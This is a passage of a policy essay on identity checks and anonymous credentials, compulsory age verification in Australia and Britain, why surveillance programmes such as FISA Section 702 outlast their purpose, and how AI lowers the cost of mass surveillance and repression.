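About 850 million people had no official identity document, according to a figure Adler and colleagues cited in 2024. Many refugees are in a similar position. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company can't make exceptions, so a person without papers has no other way to pass the check.

Independent researchers may have identity documents but no employer. Someone who looks for software flaws while working alone can get Anthropic's lowest tier of access but not the tier for writing attack tools, however skilled they are. Similarly, applicants for the company's team plan for scientists must be principal investigators at an academic or nonprofit institution, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, although any researcher can apply for credits. Accreditation is a reasonable sign of good faith, but it favours established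 firms over newcomers.

Access can also depend on nationality and location. OpenAI may block accounts that use its API from a country outside its supported list, which does not include Belarus. The rule therefore keeps out Belarusian dissidents as well as the Belarusian security services, who will find it easier than the dissidents will to obtain foreign identity documents.

Someone wrongly rejected by a check may not find out why. OpenAI doesn't give details of individual decisions, and its staff can't override the result. Anthropic offers a form for contacting a person, but the company can narrow or withdraw vetted access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

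### Proving one thing and nothing else

Cryptographers have been designing credentials that don't identify their holders since the 1980s. An issuer, such as a passport office, vouches for the holder, who then proves something to a verifier, such as an online forum. Adler and colleagues sketch a version that works roughly like this:

1. The holder shows the issuer a passport. The issuer checks that it hasn't already given this person a credential.
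2. The holder's phone creates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key stays on the phone, and the issuer adds the public key to a list of valid keys.
3. When the holder joins the forum, the phone combines the private key with the forum's name to calculate a code. The same key always produces the same code for that forum, but an unrelated-looking code for any other service.
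4. The phone sends the code along with a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the forum that the sender has the private key for one of the public keys on the list, and that the code came from that private key. It doesn't reveal which public key it was.
5. The forum checks whether anyone has used the code before. If not, it opens an account.

The issuer learns that a named person has a credential, but not where that person uses it. The forum learns that its new member is a real person who hasn't joined before. If the two later pool their records, they can't match the issuer's names and public keys to the forum's codes without the private keys.

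This protects people better than Germany's Luca app did, because only the holder's phone can make the connection, so the police can't persuade an official to make it. The forum can still enforce its rules. If it bans a member and keeps their code, they can't use the same credential to open a second account.

A similar method works for age. The issuer signs a date of birth, and the phone proves that the date is at least 18 years in the past without revealing it.

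However, the mathematics protects only the credential. A forum that records internet addresses or takes card payments can still identify its members from those records. The proof also hides a member only among other people with the credential, so if an issuer had enrolled just 12 people, the forum would know that its member was one of them. The paper also assumes that AI can't break strong cryptography, which was a safer assumption in 2024 than it is now.

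### The European wallet

Every European Union member state must soon offer its residents a digital identity wallet, a phone app that links their national ID to items such as driving licences, diplomas and professional qualifications, as the law firm Kennedys explains in *The European Digital Identity Framework*. Residents could use the wallet to prove their name, age or profession, and they can show one item without the others.

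The EU's digital identity wallet is expected to launch across the EU on 24 December 2026, according to *EU Digital Identity Wallet*, from Latvia's Ministry of Smart Administration and Regional Development. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency found no deployed or certified wallet early in the year, and that the Commission doubted every country would be ready in time.

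A user who shows only a single item can still be traced. In the wallet's basic design, the issuer puts an ordinary digital signature on each credential, which the verifier sees. If the two compare records, they can match the signature and identify the user. Issuers can reduce this risk with batches of single-use credentials, so that two websites don't see the same signature. But the issuer made every credential in the batch and can still recognise them. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove this link. The first release of the EU's separate age-check app, in July 2025, used batches and left zero-knowledge proofs for later.

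In March 2026, the digital rights groups EDRi and epicenter.works complained that draft rules weakened the wallet's promise of untraceability and added compulsory facial biometrics, according to GDPRLocal's *EU Digital Identity Wallet* (2026). If they are right, Europeans will have a convenient way to reveal less to websites, but will still have to trust issuers not to help trace them.

### What a better credential doesn't fix

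Even if credentials are perfectly anonymous, the issuer can still refuse to give someone one. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could use this power against dissidents. Cancelling a stolen credential is also a problem, because the issuer needs to know which key belonged to the victim, and the simplest way is to keep a list of names and keys. Short expiry dates make the list less necessary, but they also let an official cut somebody off by not renewing their credential.

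The paper's remedy is to have several issuers, each giving a person only one credential. If a forum accepted five issuers, one person could open five accounts, which is too few for a swarm. Someone refused by one issuer could also try another.

Some people will sell or lend their credentials. At $20 each, 10,000 fake accounts would cost $200,000, which would deter most spammers but not a government. A government that issues credentials could invent 10,000 citizens instead. Websites would therefore have to decide which governments to trust, and honest citizens of the others would lose out again.

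An identity check that costs almost nothing and reveals almost nothing about the user is easy to justify, so more services may demand it. The European wallet is voluntary for users, who can keep other forms of electronic ID, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from Estonia's information system authority (RIA). But some services will have to accept it, and once most people have it, a newspaper's comment section could ask for it too. In India, banks required Aadhaar, the national biometric ID, to open an account until a Supreme Court ruling stopped them.

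### What happened when age checks became compulsory

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Within days, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* (2026). That is about two accounts for every Australian aged 10 to 16.

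The effect on children was much smaller. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and again three months afterwards (*Early days, early insights*, 2026). The share with an account on a covered platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share who had used such a platform in the previous four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Some of that use was lawful, because the law restricts accounts and anyone can watch YouTube without one. Many of the 4.7 million accounts were presumably duplicates or ones that children no longer used.

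Few children needed clever tricks to keep their accounts. Among those who still had one, about half said a platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age, 18% said a platform had guessed it wrongly, and 37% had listed a false age. Far fewer had used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. The survey is mainly evidence of weak enforcement, and the regulator had only just begun to get tougher. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* announced investigations in March 2026. An unwelcome side effect of the restrictions was that the share of parents who didn't know their child had recently used social media rose from 23% to 33%.

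Britain has required stronger age checks since 25 July 2025, mainly for pornography and for material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The largest pornography sites introduced them, and the regulator Ofcom estimated that visits to such sites fell by about a third in three months. Nobody knows how much of the fall came from children. Adults who refused to show ID also stayed away, and others used VPNs. Ofcom counted about 650,000 daily VPN users before the change, more than 1.4 million in mid-August and about 900,000 in November.

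Some British users got past an age check on the chat service Discord by showing its face scan a character from the video game *Death Stranding*. Age checks also kept adults from material unrelated to pornography. The BBC found that X and Reddit were hiding some posts about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza from users who hadn't proved their age.

Checks can also create collections of documents that are worth stealing. In October 2025, Discord announced that hackers who broke into a contractor's system might have taken ID photos of about 70,000 users. Many of them had sent the photos to appeal a decision about their age. In July 2025, hackers took about 13,000 selfies and ID photos from Tea, an app on which women warn each other about dangerous men. Tea had collected the photos to check that its members were women, and had promised in its privacy policy to delete them. With a zero-knowledge proof,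 neither company would have had these photos.

### Who needs anonymity, and who needs a name

False identities cause real harm. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters used AI to imitate colleagues. People who lose their savings to a fraudster may never find out who took the money, and victims of harassment often see the same person return under a new name.

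Most of these victims would benefit from checks that don't apply to everyone. Arup's employee needed a reliable way to check whether the caller was the firm's finance chief, and a company can arrange that among its own staff. Banks already verify their customers. A forum can remove a harasser by banning a credential, without learning whose it is.

Some people, by contrast, are safe only if no list connects their name with their account. A dissident may go to prison if the government obtains such a list. A nurse who tells a journalist about deaths in a hospital may be fired, and a woman hiding from a violent husband may be killed. There are far fewer such people than fraud victims, but the harm can be worse, and a refund can't undo it. People who need anonymity also have to believe that the system protects them. Someone who can't judge the cryptography may keep quiet even if it works well.

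From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. According to official figures, the share of abusive comments fell by only about one percentage point. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of 35 million users of the Nate and Cyworld websites. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012 after finding little sign that it had reduced illegal posts.

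That is poor evidence for requiring names on ordinary websites, but it doesn't settle whether to require them for access to a model that can help break into a power grid. One malicious user of such a model could do enormous damage, and the check would affect only people who apply for access. Cryptographers have designed credentials that contain the holder's name in encrypted form, which a court and an independent body could decrypt together after a crime. This would suit a professional hacker who works for clients, but it would be less reassuring to a dissident, because the court might belong to the government she is hiding from.

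## Why does monitoring outlast its purpose, and what has ended it?

South Korea kept its real-name rule for five years, despite official figures showing almost no benefit, until the Constitutional Court ended it. Surveillance systems often outlast the reasons for them, even when nobody plans it, because several ordinary pressures make a system easier to keep than to close.

### How a system gets stuck

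The simplest reason monitoring continues is that the money to build it has already been spent. Suppose a camera network costs $100 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and will last ten years. A government should build it only if it expects benefits of at least $20 million a year. Once the network is built, the $100 million can't be recovered, so the network is worth running if its benefits exceed $10 million a year. An honest review could therefore justify keeping a system that is little more than half as useful as promised. The calculation is sound, but it omits the harm to privacy unless someone includes it.

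Agencies and suppliers also have budgets, jobs and contracts to protect. After a man tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, the former homeland security secretary Michael Chertoff called for more body scanners at airports. His consulting firm's clients included Rapiscan, which made the scanners. He may have been right, but the people who know a system best are often the ones who would lose if it closed. Congress later set a deadline for scanners to show a generic outline instead of the passenger's naked body. Rapiscan couldn't meet it, and its machines left American airports in 2013, though other companies' scanners stayed.

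A system becomes even harder to remove when other users come to depend on its data. Britain set up a National Register in 1939 for conscription, security and rationing, and by 1950 about 39 government agencies were using it. People had to carry identity cards until February 1952, nearly seven years after the war ended. By then a motorist named Clarence Willcock had refused to show his card to a policeman, and the Lord Chief Justice had criticised the police for routinely demanding cards. The cards were abolished, but the National Health Service took over the register and used it to keep track of patients.

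Officials also fear being blamed for the next attack, and this fear has helped keep BioWatch running. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, defended such caution in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). He said the lapse of one surveillance law was clearly not a horrific risk, but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could reduce to zero. Gerstell was talking about a lapse through inaction, but if his standard were applied generally, no programme could ever end, since closing one always carries some risk.

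Secrecy makes these problems worse by hiding failure. The NSA collected Americans' e-mail metadata in bulk until December 2011, but the public learned of it only in 2013. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall then said that officials had significantly exaggerated the programme's effectiveness to Congress and the surveillance court. Outsiders also struggled to tell how much the programme's end had changed. In 2015 The New York Times reported that the NSA could get much of the same information by collecting it abroad, under different rules.

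### The ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs gave the best-known general account of this in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of American government. In his account, government grows quickly in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not to the size it would have reached without the crisis, so each emergency ratchets it up. Higgs cared more about authority than spending. Laws and precedents stay available after the crisis, and the public gets used to them. For example, when Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country in 1933, he relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress had passed in 1917 for the war against Germany.

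The evidence since then is mixed. American federal spending rose from about 10% of GDP in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, then fell below 12% by 1948. This barely fits the ratchet, because nearly all of the increase was temporary. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that civil liberties show no general ratchet, since American governments mostly lifted wartime restrictions when the wars ended.

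By contrast, Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2021) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Causation may partly run the other way, because a leader who already wants to weaken parliament has a reason to declare an emergency. The study also measures democratic decline as a whole, so it provides little evidence about surveillance in particular.

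Two recent cases show how much the type of crisis affects whether emergency powers end. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. It ended in November 2017, but only after a new law had written versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law, including searches of homes and orders confining people to one town. Parliament postponed the expiry date of those powers, then abolished it in 2021. In Britain, most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020 expired on schedule two years later, much as the tracking systems built for COVID-19 closed. Voters could see that the pandemic emergency was over, but no one can say when the threat of terrorism has ended.

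### Section 702 and the sunset clause

A sunset clause ends a legal power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. It is meant to make the power's supporters win a vote to keep it. The Patriot Act's record is discouraging. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is a harder test, because Congress attached a new expiration date every time it renewed it. Section 702 lets the government order American phone, e-mail and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The agencies choose targets by phone number or e-mail address, and they had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the general procedures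 once a year, but not each target.

The origins of Section 702 fit Higgs's thesis well. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) traces the section to collection that the George W. Bush administration began outside FISA after 11 September 2001 because it considered FISA's procedures too burdensome. The practice came to light in 2005. In 2007 the surveillance court began to require its approval for each target, and the administration asked Congress for easier rules. Congress then put the emergency practice into statute, first with a 180-day law in August 2007 and then with Section 702 in July 2008.

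The collection includes messages between Americans and its targets. The FBI can search it for an American by name without a warrant. A court opinion released in May 2023 revealed that FBI staff had broken the rules on searches more than 278,000 times. They had searched for people suspected of taking part in the Capitol attack, people arrested at protests over the killing of George Floyd, and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

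The FBI's rules are much tighter now, and a supervisor or lawyer generally has to approve such a search in advance. An official fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, puts the FBI's searches for Americans at 119,383 in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The government's annual report calls the 2025 increase slight, though it was 34%. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, told Congress that the FBI had failed to track all of its searches, and she thinks the true totals may be much higher (Goitein, 2026).

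The government's case for Section 702 is stronger than its case for bulk phone records ever was. According to officials, over 60% of the intelligence briefing that the president receives each day draws on Section 702 material. The NSA also used Section 702 to read Najibullah Zazi's e-mails about explosives. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) quotes the Joint Chiefs of Staff as saying that losing the power would increase the risk to American forces. The 60% figure shows that analysts use the material heavily, but not how much they would lose under stricter rules.

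The main dispute is over a narrower reform, requiring a warrant for searches about Americans, which would leave the collection on foreigners alone. In 2023 the majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had reviewed the phone-records programme, found Section 702 valuable overall but saw much less evidence that the searches about Americans were valuable. It recommended that a court approve them. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has published the opposing legal argument, that the Fourth Amendment doesn't require a warrant for searches reasonably designed to acquire foreign intelligence. A federal judge in Brooklyn took the reformers' side in a ruling released in January 2025.

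Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The deadlines gave reformers leverage, and the 2024 law banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target and tightened the FBI's rules. But supporters of the programme used the same deadline to add international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence and to extend the duty to assist to many more companies with access to communications equipment. The surveillance court has since approved a new certification for counternarcotics, Executive Gov reports. Section 702 grew out of the response to al-Qaeda, but it now covers the supply of fentanyl because Congress openly expanded it at a renewal that was meant to provide a check.

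### The lapse that did not stop collection

The 2024 renewal of Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress passed short extensions while it argued, and by early June a three-year deal with moderate reforms looked possible. Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had long supported Section 702 refused to renew it while Pulte was the president's choice. The House voted down an extension on 11 June, and the law lapsed at the end of the next day, for the first time since 2008, as EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) had predicted. The sunset took effect because of a dispute over who would control the information, not because Congress had concluded that the programme was failing.

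Collection continued after the lapse, because the surveillance court had approved the procedures for another year in March, three months earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that under the law's transition rules, any order, authorisation or directive already issued stays in force until its own expiry date. Companies must still comply, and they keep their protection from lawsuits. According to McDaniel, a company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day. The Brennan Center calculates that the approval runs until 17 March 2027, about nine months after Congress let the power lapse.

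Because each approval lasts a year, a government that obtains one shortly before the sunset deadline can continue monitoring for almost a year afterwards. In this case, the public also can't read the approval. In April the two leading members of the Senate intelligence committee asked the administration to publish the order within 15 days, but as of 4 December it had not appeared.

When the approval expires, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. For 350,000 targets, that would mean nearly 1,000 applications a day, so the government would have to stop most of the collection or find another legal basis for it. A week before the lapse, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to draft, "if necessary", an executive order to fill the gap. The programme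 would then rest on presidential authority, much as it did when it started in 2001.

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not restored Section 702. In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the director of the CIA jointly asked it to, warning that delay would endanger lives. Supporters want to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill before the new Congress begins, with Democrats in control of both chambers. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, as saying that a renewal next year would be "a very different 702". In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), Wyden says he has never felt so close to real reform. In mid-November it was still undecided whether the defense bill would include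 a renewal. *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026) describes a letter from 27 groups opposing the plan. If the renewal is attached, lawmakers who object to the surveillance will have to vote against the whole defense bill to stop it, which more or less defeats the purpose of a sunset.

### A watchdog without a quorum

Unlike a deadline, a standing watchdog could in principle examine a programme's results and publish them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did this for the phone records programme. Congress created the board because the commission on the September 2001 attacks had recommended one. It has up to five members, who serve fixed terms and may not all come from the same party.

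On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump took office, a White House official e-mailed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, asking them to resign within two days. They didn't, and the president dismissed all three (JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025)). That left Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member. The board needs three members for a quorum and cannot start new projects without one, according to Just Security's *"Fired" Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. Williams told Privacy Daily that the board was still doing important, independent work on a limited scale (*Fired Democratic PCLOB Member Considering Legal Action* (2025)).

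Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the dismissals were unlawful and ordered that the two be reinstated. He wrote that if the president could remove members at will, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). An appeals court suspended the order in July, and in October it put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided Trump v. Slaughter, a similar case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

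The Supreme Court ruled for the president in *Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, overturning a 90-year-old precedent that had let Congress protect members of certain independent agencies from dismissal at will (CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling*). The ruling made an exception for the Federal Reserve. LeBlanc and Felten's appeal was apparently still undecided in mid-November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to side with them. To win, they have to show that Congress meant to limit the president's power to remove them, which the appeals court treated as an open question, and that Congress can still do so after *Slaughter*.

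Even a victory might change little. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but Felten could have stayed until January 2026 at the latest (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). LeBlanc and Williams would still be one member short of a quorum, and the president chooses whom to nominate for the other seats. The board could expose a failing programme only as long as the president tolerated it. Congress therefore fought over Section 702 in 2026 without a watchdog able to open a new investigation.

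### What ended, and who had to agree

The NSA chose to end its call-records programme in early 2019, after repeated legal errors and very little useful intelligence. By then Congress had made the programme harder to run and its numbers more public, so ending it may have been less against the agency's interest than it looks. That August the administration still asked Congress to make the legal power permanent, in case it became useful again. The power expired under its sunset clause in March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on a renewal, though it remained available for investigations that had already begun. Sunset clauses seem to work best when the agency running a programme no longer wants it.

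In Europe, judges ended the monitoring, at least for a while. After the bombings in Madrid and London, the EU adopted a directive in 2006 that made phone and internet companies keep everyone's metadata for between six months and two years. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in April 2014, without needing any government's agreement. The judges objected that the directive covered practically the whole population, including people with no link to serious crime, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access to the data.

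But many countries had their own retention laws, and some of these outlasted the directive. Britain passed a replacement within about three months, taking it through the House of Commons in one day. When the Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that countries could not require indiscriminate retention to fight crime, Britain had already passed another law. In 2020 the court allowed general retention for a limited time during a serious threat to national security. France used that exception in 2021 to order companies to keep data for a year, and kept renewing the order.

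In Germany, by contrast, the Constitutional Court struck down the national law in 2010. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute in Freiburg found no sign that police solved fewer crimes without the data, though the researchers had only a short period to study. Parliament passed a narrower law in 2015, but the regulator stopped enforcing it in 2017 after another court ruling. Judges can stop a programme against a government's wishes, but they may have to do it again each time the government writes a new law, and someone has to bring each case.

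Britain's identity card scheme is the clearest example of a system that ended completely. The Labour government passed the Identity Cards Act in 2006 and planned a central register of fingerprints and dozens of other details about each person. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats both promised to abolish the scheme, and the Conservatives warned potential contractors that they would. When the two parties formed a government in May 2010, only about 15,000 people had cards. Parliament repealed the act that December, and in February 2011 contractors wiped and shredded about 500 hard disks and 100 backup tapes.

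The scheme was easy to abolish because it was young. No bank or hospital relied on it, and most of the money was still unspent. Abolition also took an election, so it depended on who held office. But because the disks had been destroyed, another Labour government could not simply switch the old register back on when it announced a national digital ID in September 2025. The wartime register, by contrast, had survived the end of its identity cards because nobody destroyed it.

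Not collecting data gives the same protection without needing an election first. In October 2026 the messaging service Signal received a grand jury subpoena in an ordinary criminal case and handed over the dates of the account's creation and last connection, which was all it had. A demand under Section 702 could not have produced the messages either, regardless of whether Congress had renewed the law or who ran the intelligence agencies. A government could still require a company to redesign its service, but it would be asking for a new surveillance power from people who don't yet depend on it.

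## How does surveillance change who holds power?

A government gains little from collecting people's messages until somebody reads them, and reading them used to take an enormous staff. In the 1980s the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 85,000 employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, according to *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019). Roughly one in every 74 inhabitants worked for or informed for the Stasi, a ratio that would require 4.6 million people in the United States. Even with that many people, East Germany could keep files on only a little over a third of its population, according to Tucker's *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*.

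### Readers, informers and soldiers

Although all those people could have refused or done the job badly, refusal was a weaker check on the regime than one might expect. The Stasi rarely forced people to inform and generally turned volunteers away, yet it found 142,000 who agreed, some out of conviction and others for help with their careers.

AI can do most of the reading that surveillance would otherwise require people to do. Suppose a government has the messages of 100 million people who each write 2,000 words a day. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take 1.7 million people working eight hours a day with no days off. A language model that costs ten cents per million tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word) could read them for about $10 million a year. Small commercial models had reached that price by 2025, and even at 100 times the price, the model would be much cheaper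 than the human readers.

In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) makes the same point about the NSA, which used to collect far more than it could analyse. Ball, who worked on the Snowden leaks for *The Guardian*, thinks the technology for automated mass surveillance already exists and that only policy and budgets stand in the way. The article's opening account of a crackdown on protesters is fictional.

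False alarms are also less of a problem for a ruler looking for opponents than for an agency looking for terrorists. When the targets are very rare, most of a message scanner's alarms are false. But if one message in 100 expresses sympathy with a protest movement, and a scanner catches 99% of those messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about 91% of its alarms will be correct. So the same software is much better at finding a large opposition than a lone attacker, and a ruler who doesn't mind punishing innocent people can tolerate the remaining false alarms.

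A government that watches its citizens still needs people to make arrests. The Stasi knew a great deal about East Germany's dissidents, but in October 1989 the security forces in Leipzig did not move against a crowd of about 70,000, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later. The political scientist Minxin Pei, whom Cheung (2024) interviewed, argues that China's system of control also depends more on human labour than on facial recognition and GPS tracking.

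But technology can make the people who carry out rulers' orders more obedient. Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) describes Han Zhang's research on what Zhang calls a "two-layer panopticon". Rulers used to have little idea whether local police and neighbourhood workers were patrolling and reporting. Digital systems can watch these workers as well as the public, which makes quiet refusal harder. Some punishments hardly need local agents. For example, officials in Zhengzhou turned protesters' health codes red.

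### Effects on individuals

In June 2013 Snowden's leaks revealed PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained data from Google and other internet companies. Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015) compares Google searches for 282 terms in the United States and its ten largest trading partners before and after the news. Searches for the terms that online workers rated most likely to get somebody into trouble with the US government fell by roughly 10% across the eleven countries.

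Tucker wrote in a note in Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, that the fall in searches was about 5% in the United States alone. She had expected no effect, while Marthews, who ran an advocacy group, thought there might be one. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called it "a wild exaggeration" to say that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. Google publishes only a relative index, so nobody can convert these percentages into a number of searches.

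Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted the monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. Views fell by about 30% in June 2013, or 25% without the article on Hamas, whose readership surges during wars in Gaza. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15% that month, so the Snowden leaks could account for only 10 or 11 percentage points of the 25% fall. Views of articles about security agencies and infrastructure did not fall significantly.

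Penney also found a lasting change. Views of the terrorism articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month, and afterwards they fell by about 26,000 a month. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises the method but notes that the study counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. The move to phones might explain part of the gradual decline, but not a sudden drop in one month.

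Both studies measured how people reacted to learning about surveillance that had gone on for years without their knowledge. Neither tracked whether those people attended meetings or voted. Most people lose little by not reading about dirty bombs, so the results matter mainly as a sign that a monitored population may avoid other sensitive subjects too. In a November 2013 survey by PEN, an organisation of American writers, 28% of the members who responded said they had censored themselves because of the leaks. Self-censorship by writers is closer to a political effect, but members who had censored themselves may have been more likely to respond.

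The Stasi study measures the effects of decades of much more intrusive surveillance. Lichter and colleagues needed to separate the effect of informers from other differences between places. East Germany ran nearly all its policies from Berlin but let the Stasi's district offices decide how many informers to recruit, so neighbouring counties on either side of a district border could be similar in most ways but have very different numbers of informers. The researchers followed people who had lived in those counties in 1989, even if they later moved.

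On average, 38 of every 10,000 residents in a county were active informers. An increase of 14 informers per 10,000 residents reduced trust in strangers by 0.1 of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. It also reduced political engagement and people's intention to vote. The economic effects were larger. People earned €84 less a month and spent an extra 1.4% of their time unemployed, or about five days a year.

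The study can't separate the effects of surveillance from those of punishment, because the Stasi also arrested critics, blocked their promotions and kept them out of university. The researchers found that education explained much of the economic effect. ZEW's *Stasi Spying Victims Have Social and Economic Disadvantages* quotes Siegloch as saying that the consequences are shrinking with each generation and that the Stasi alone doesn't explain why eastern Germany is poorer.

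AI surveillance might damage trust less than in-person surveillance, because it doesn't require people to inform on their friends. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) reports an experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged civic participation, but digital surveillance was less likely to lower trust in other people or support for the government. A ruler could therefore use it to frighten people out of politics without causing as much of the resentment that informers create. In other Chinese survey experiments, however, people who learned more about digital control became less supportive of it, so this advantage may depend on keeping the public ignorant.

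### Effects on organised opposition

Dictators often don't know who opposes them, so they try to keep everyone content, for example by paying for public services. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that once digital surveillance lets dictators identify their most determined opponents, arresting those people is cheaper than keeping the whole population content.

Xu tested the theory by comparing Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance at different times. According to PoliSciData's summary, arrests increased and the provision of public goods declined. If that is right, people who never protest also lose, because their government has less reason to spend money on them. The method assumes that counties that adopted the systems early would otherwise have changed in the same way as the rest. A county that expected trouble might have bought the system and planned more arrests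 at the same time.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched reports of unrest in China with police purchases of facial recognition. The data covered 9,267 incidents and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog. Police bought more of the technology in the three months after unrest. Forces that had bought more of it later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs, which is the best evidence that AI replaces some of the labour of repression.

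Because police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, simply comparing unrest in places with more and less of the technology would be misleading. The researchers therefore looked at weather, which police can't control and which can make protests more likely. The same protest weather led to less unrest in places where police already had more facial recognition. AI that other government departments had bought made no such difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or more modern cities.

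The unrest data come from a database built from news reports. A city that is good at watching crowds may also be good at keeping protests out of the news, which would make surveillance look more effective than it is. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

The purchases also helped the companies. Two years after its first contract with police in a place with recent unrest, a firm was producing about 49% more software, including products for ordinary customers, and its chance of starting to export had tripled. A companion paper found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy Chinese facial recognition, especially in years of unrest. Those purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' institutions, but that doesn't show that the cameras caused it.

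Technology also helps protesters organise, so many people once expected the internet to weaken dictators. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which technology helps both rulers and their opponents. Rulers in the model can act before a protest begins, and better technology may strengthen their control overall. This shows that such an outcome is possible, but a model can't establish how common it is.

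### Joined files in the United States

American agencies used to keep much of their information separate. The tax authority, the IRS, had people's addresses, the public health insurance programme Medicaid had medical records, and the Social Security Administration had citizenship records. To fight waste and fraud, President Trump ordered agencies on 20 March 2025 to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data. Immigration enforcement soon became one of the main uses of the shared data.

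In April 2025 the IRS agreed to share addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE later asked about 1.28 million people, and the IRS found matches for about 47,000. A judge stopped the sharing in November, and in February 2026 found that the IRS had broken the law more than 42,000 times. The same week, an appeals court in a separate case declined to block the agreement itself. Congress had tightened the confidentiality of tax records in 1976, after President Nixon tried to use them against his enemies. The judge could enforce that law but couldn't undo the disclosures already made.

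Another agreement, from July 2025, gave ICE access to the records of about 79 million Medicaid patients. A judge blocked that access for the 20 states that had sued, but from January 2026 allowed ICE to use basic details such as addresses. That month 404 Media reported that ICE had a tool from the software company Palantir that maps possible targets and scores how reliable each address is. The addresses came partly from the health department.

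The government also expanded SAVE, a system for checking whether immigrants qualify for benefits. In 2025 officials connected it to Social Security records, which made it possible to check citizens in bulk, and states began to run their voter rolls through it. By early 2026 they had checked nearly 50 million registrations. About 10,000 of these, or 0.02%, led to referrals for investigation, and some of the people flagged in Texas turned out to be citizens. With so few non-citizens on the rolls, even a small error rate can put many legitimate voters under suspicion.

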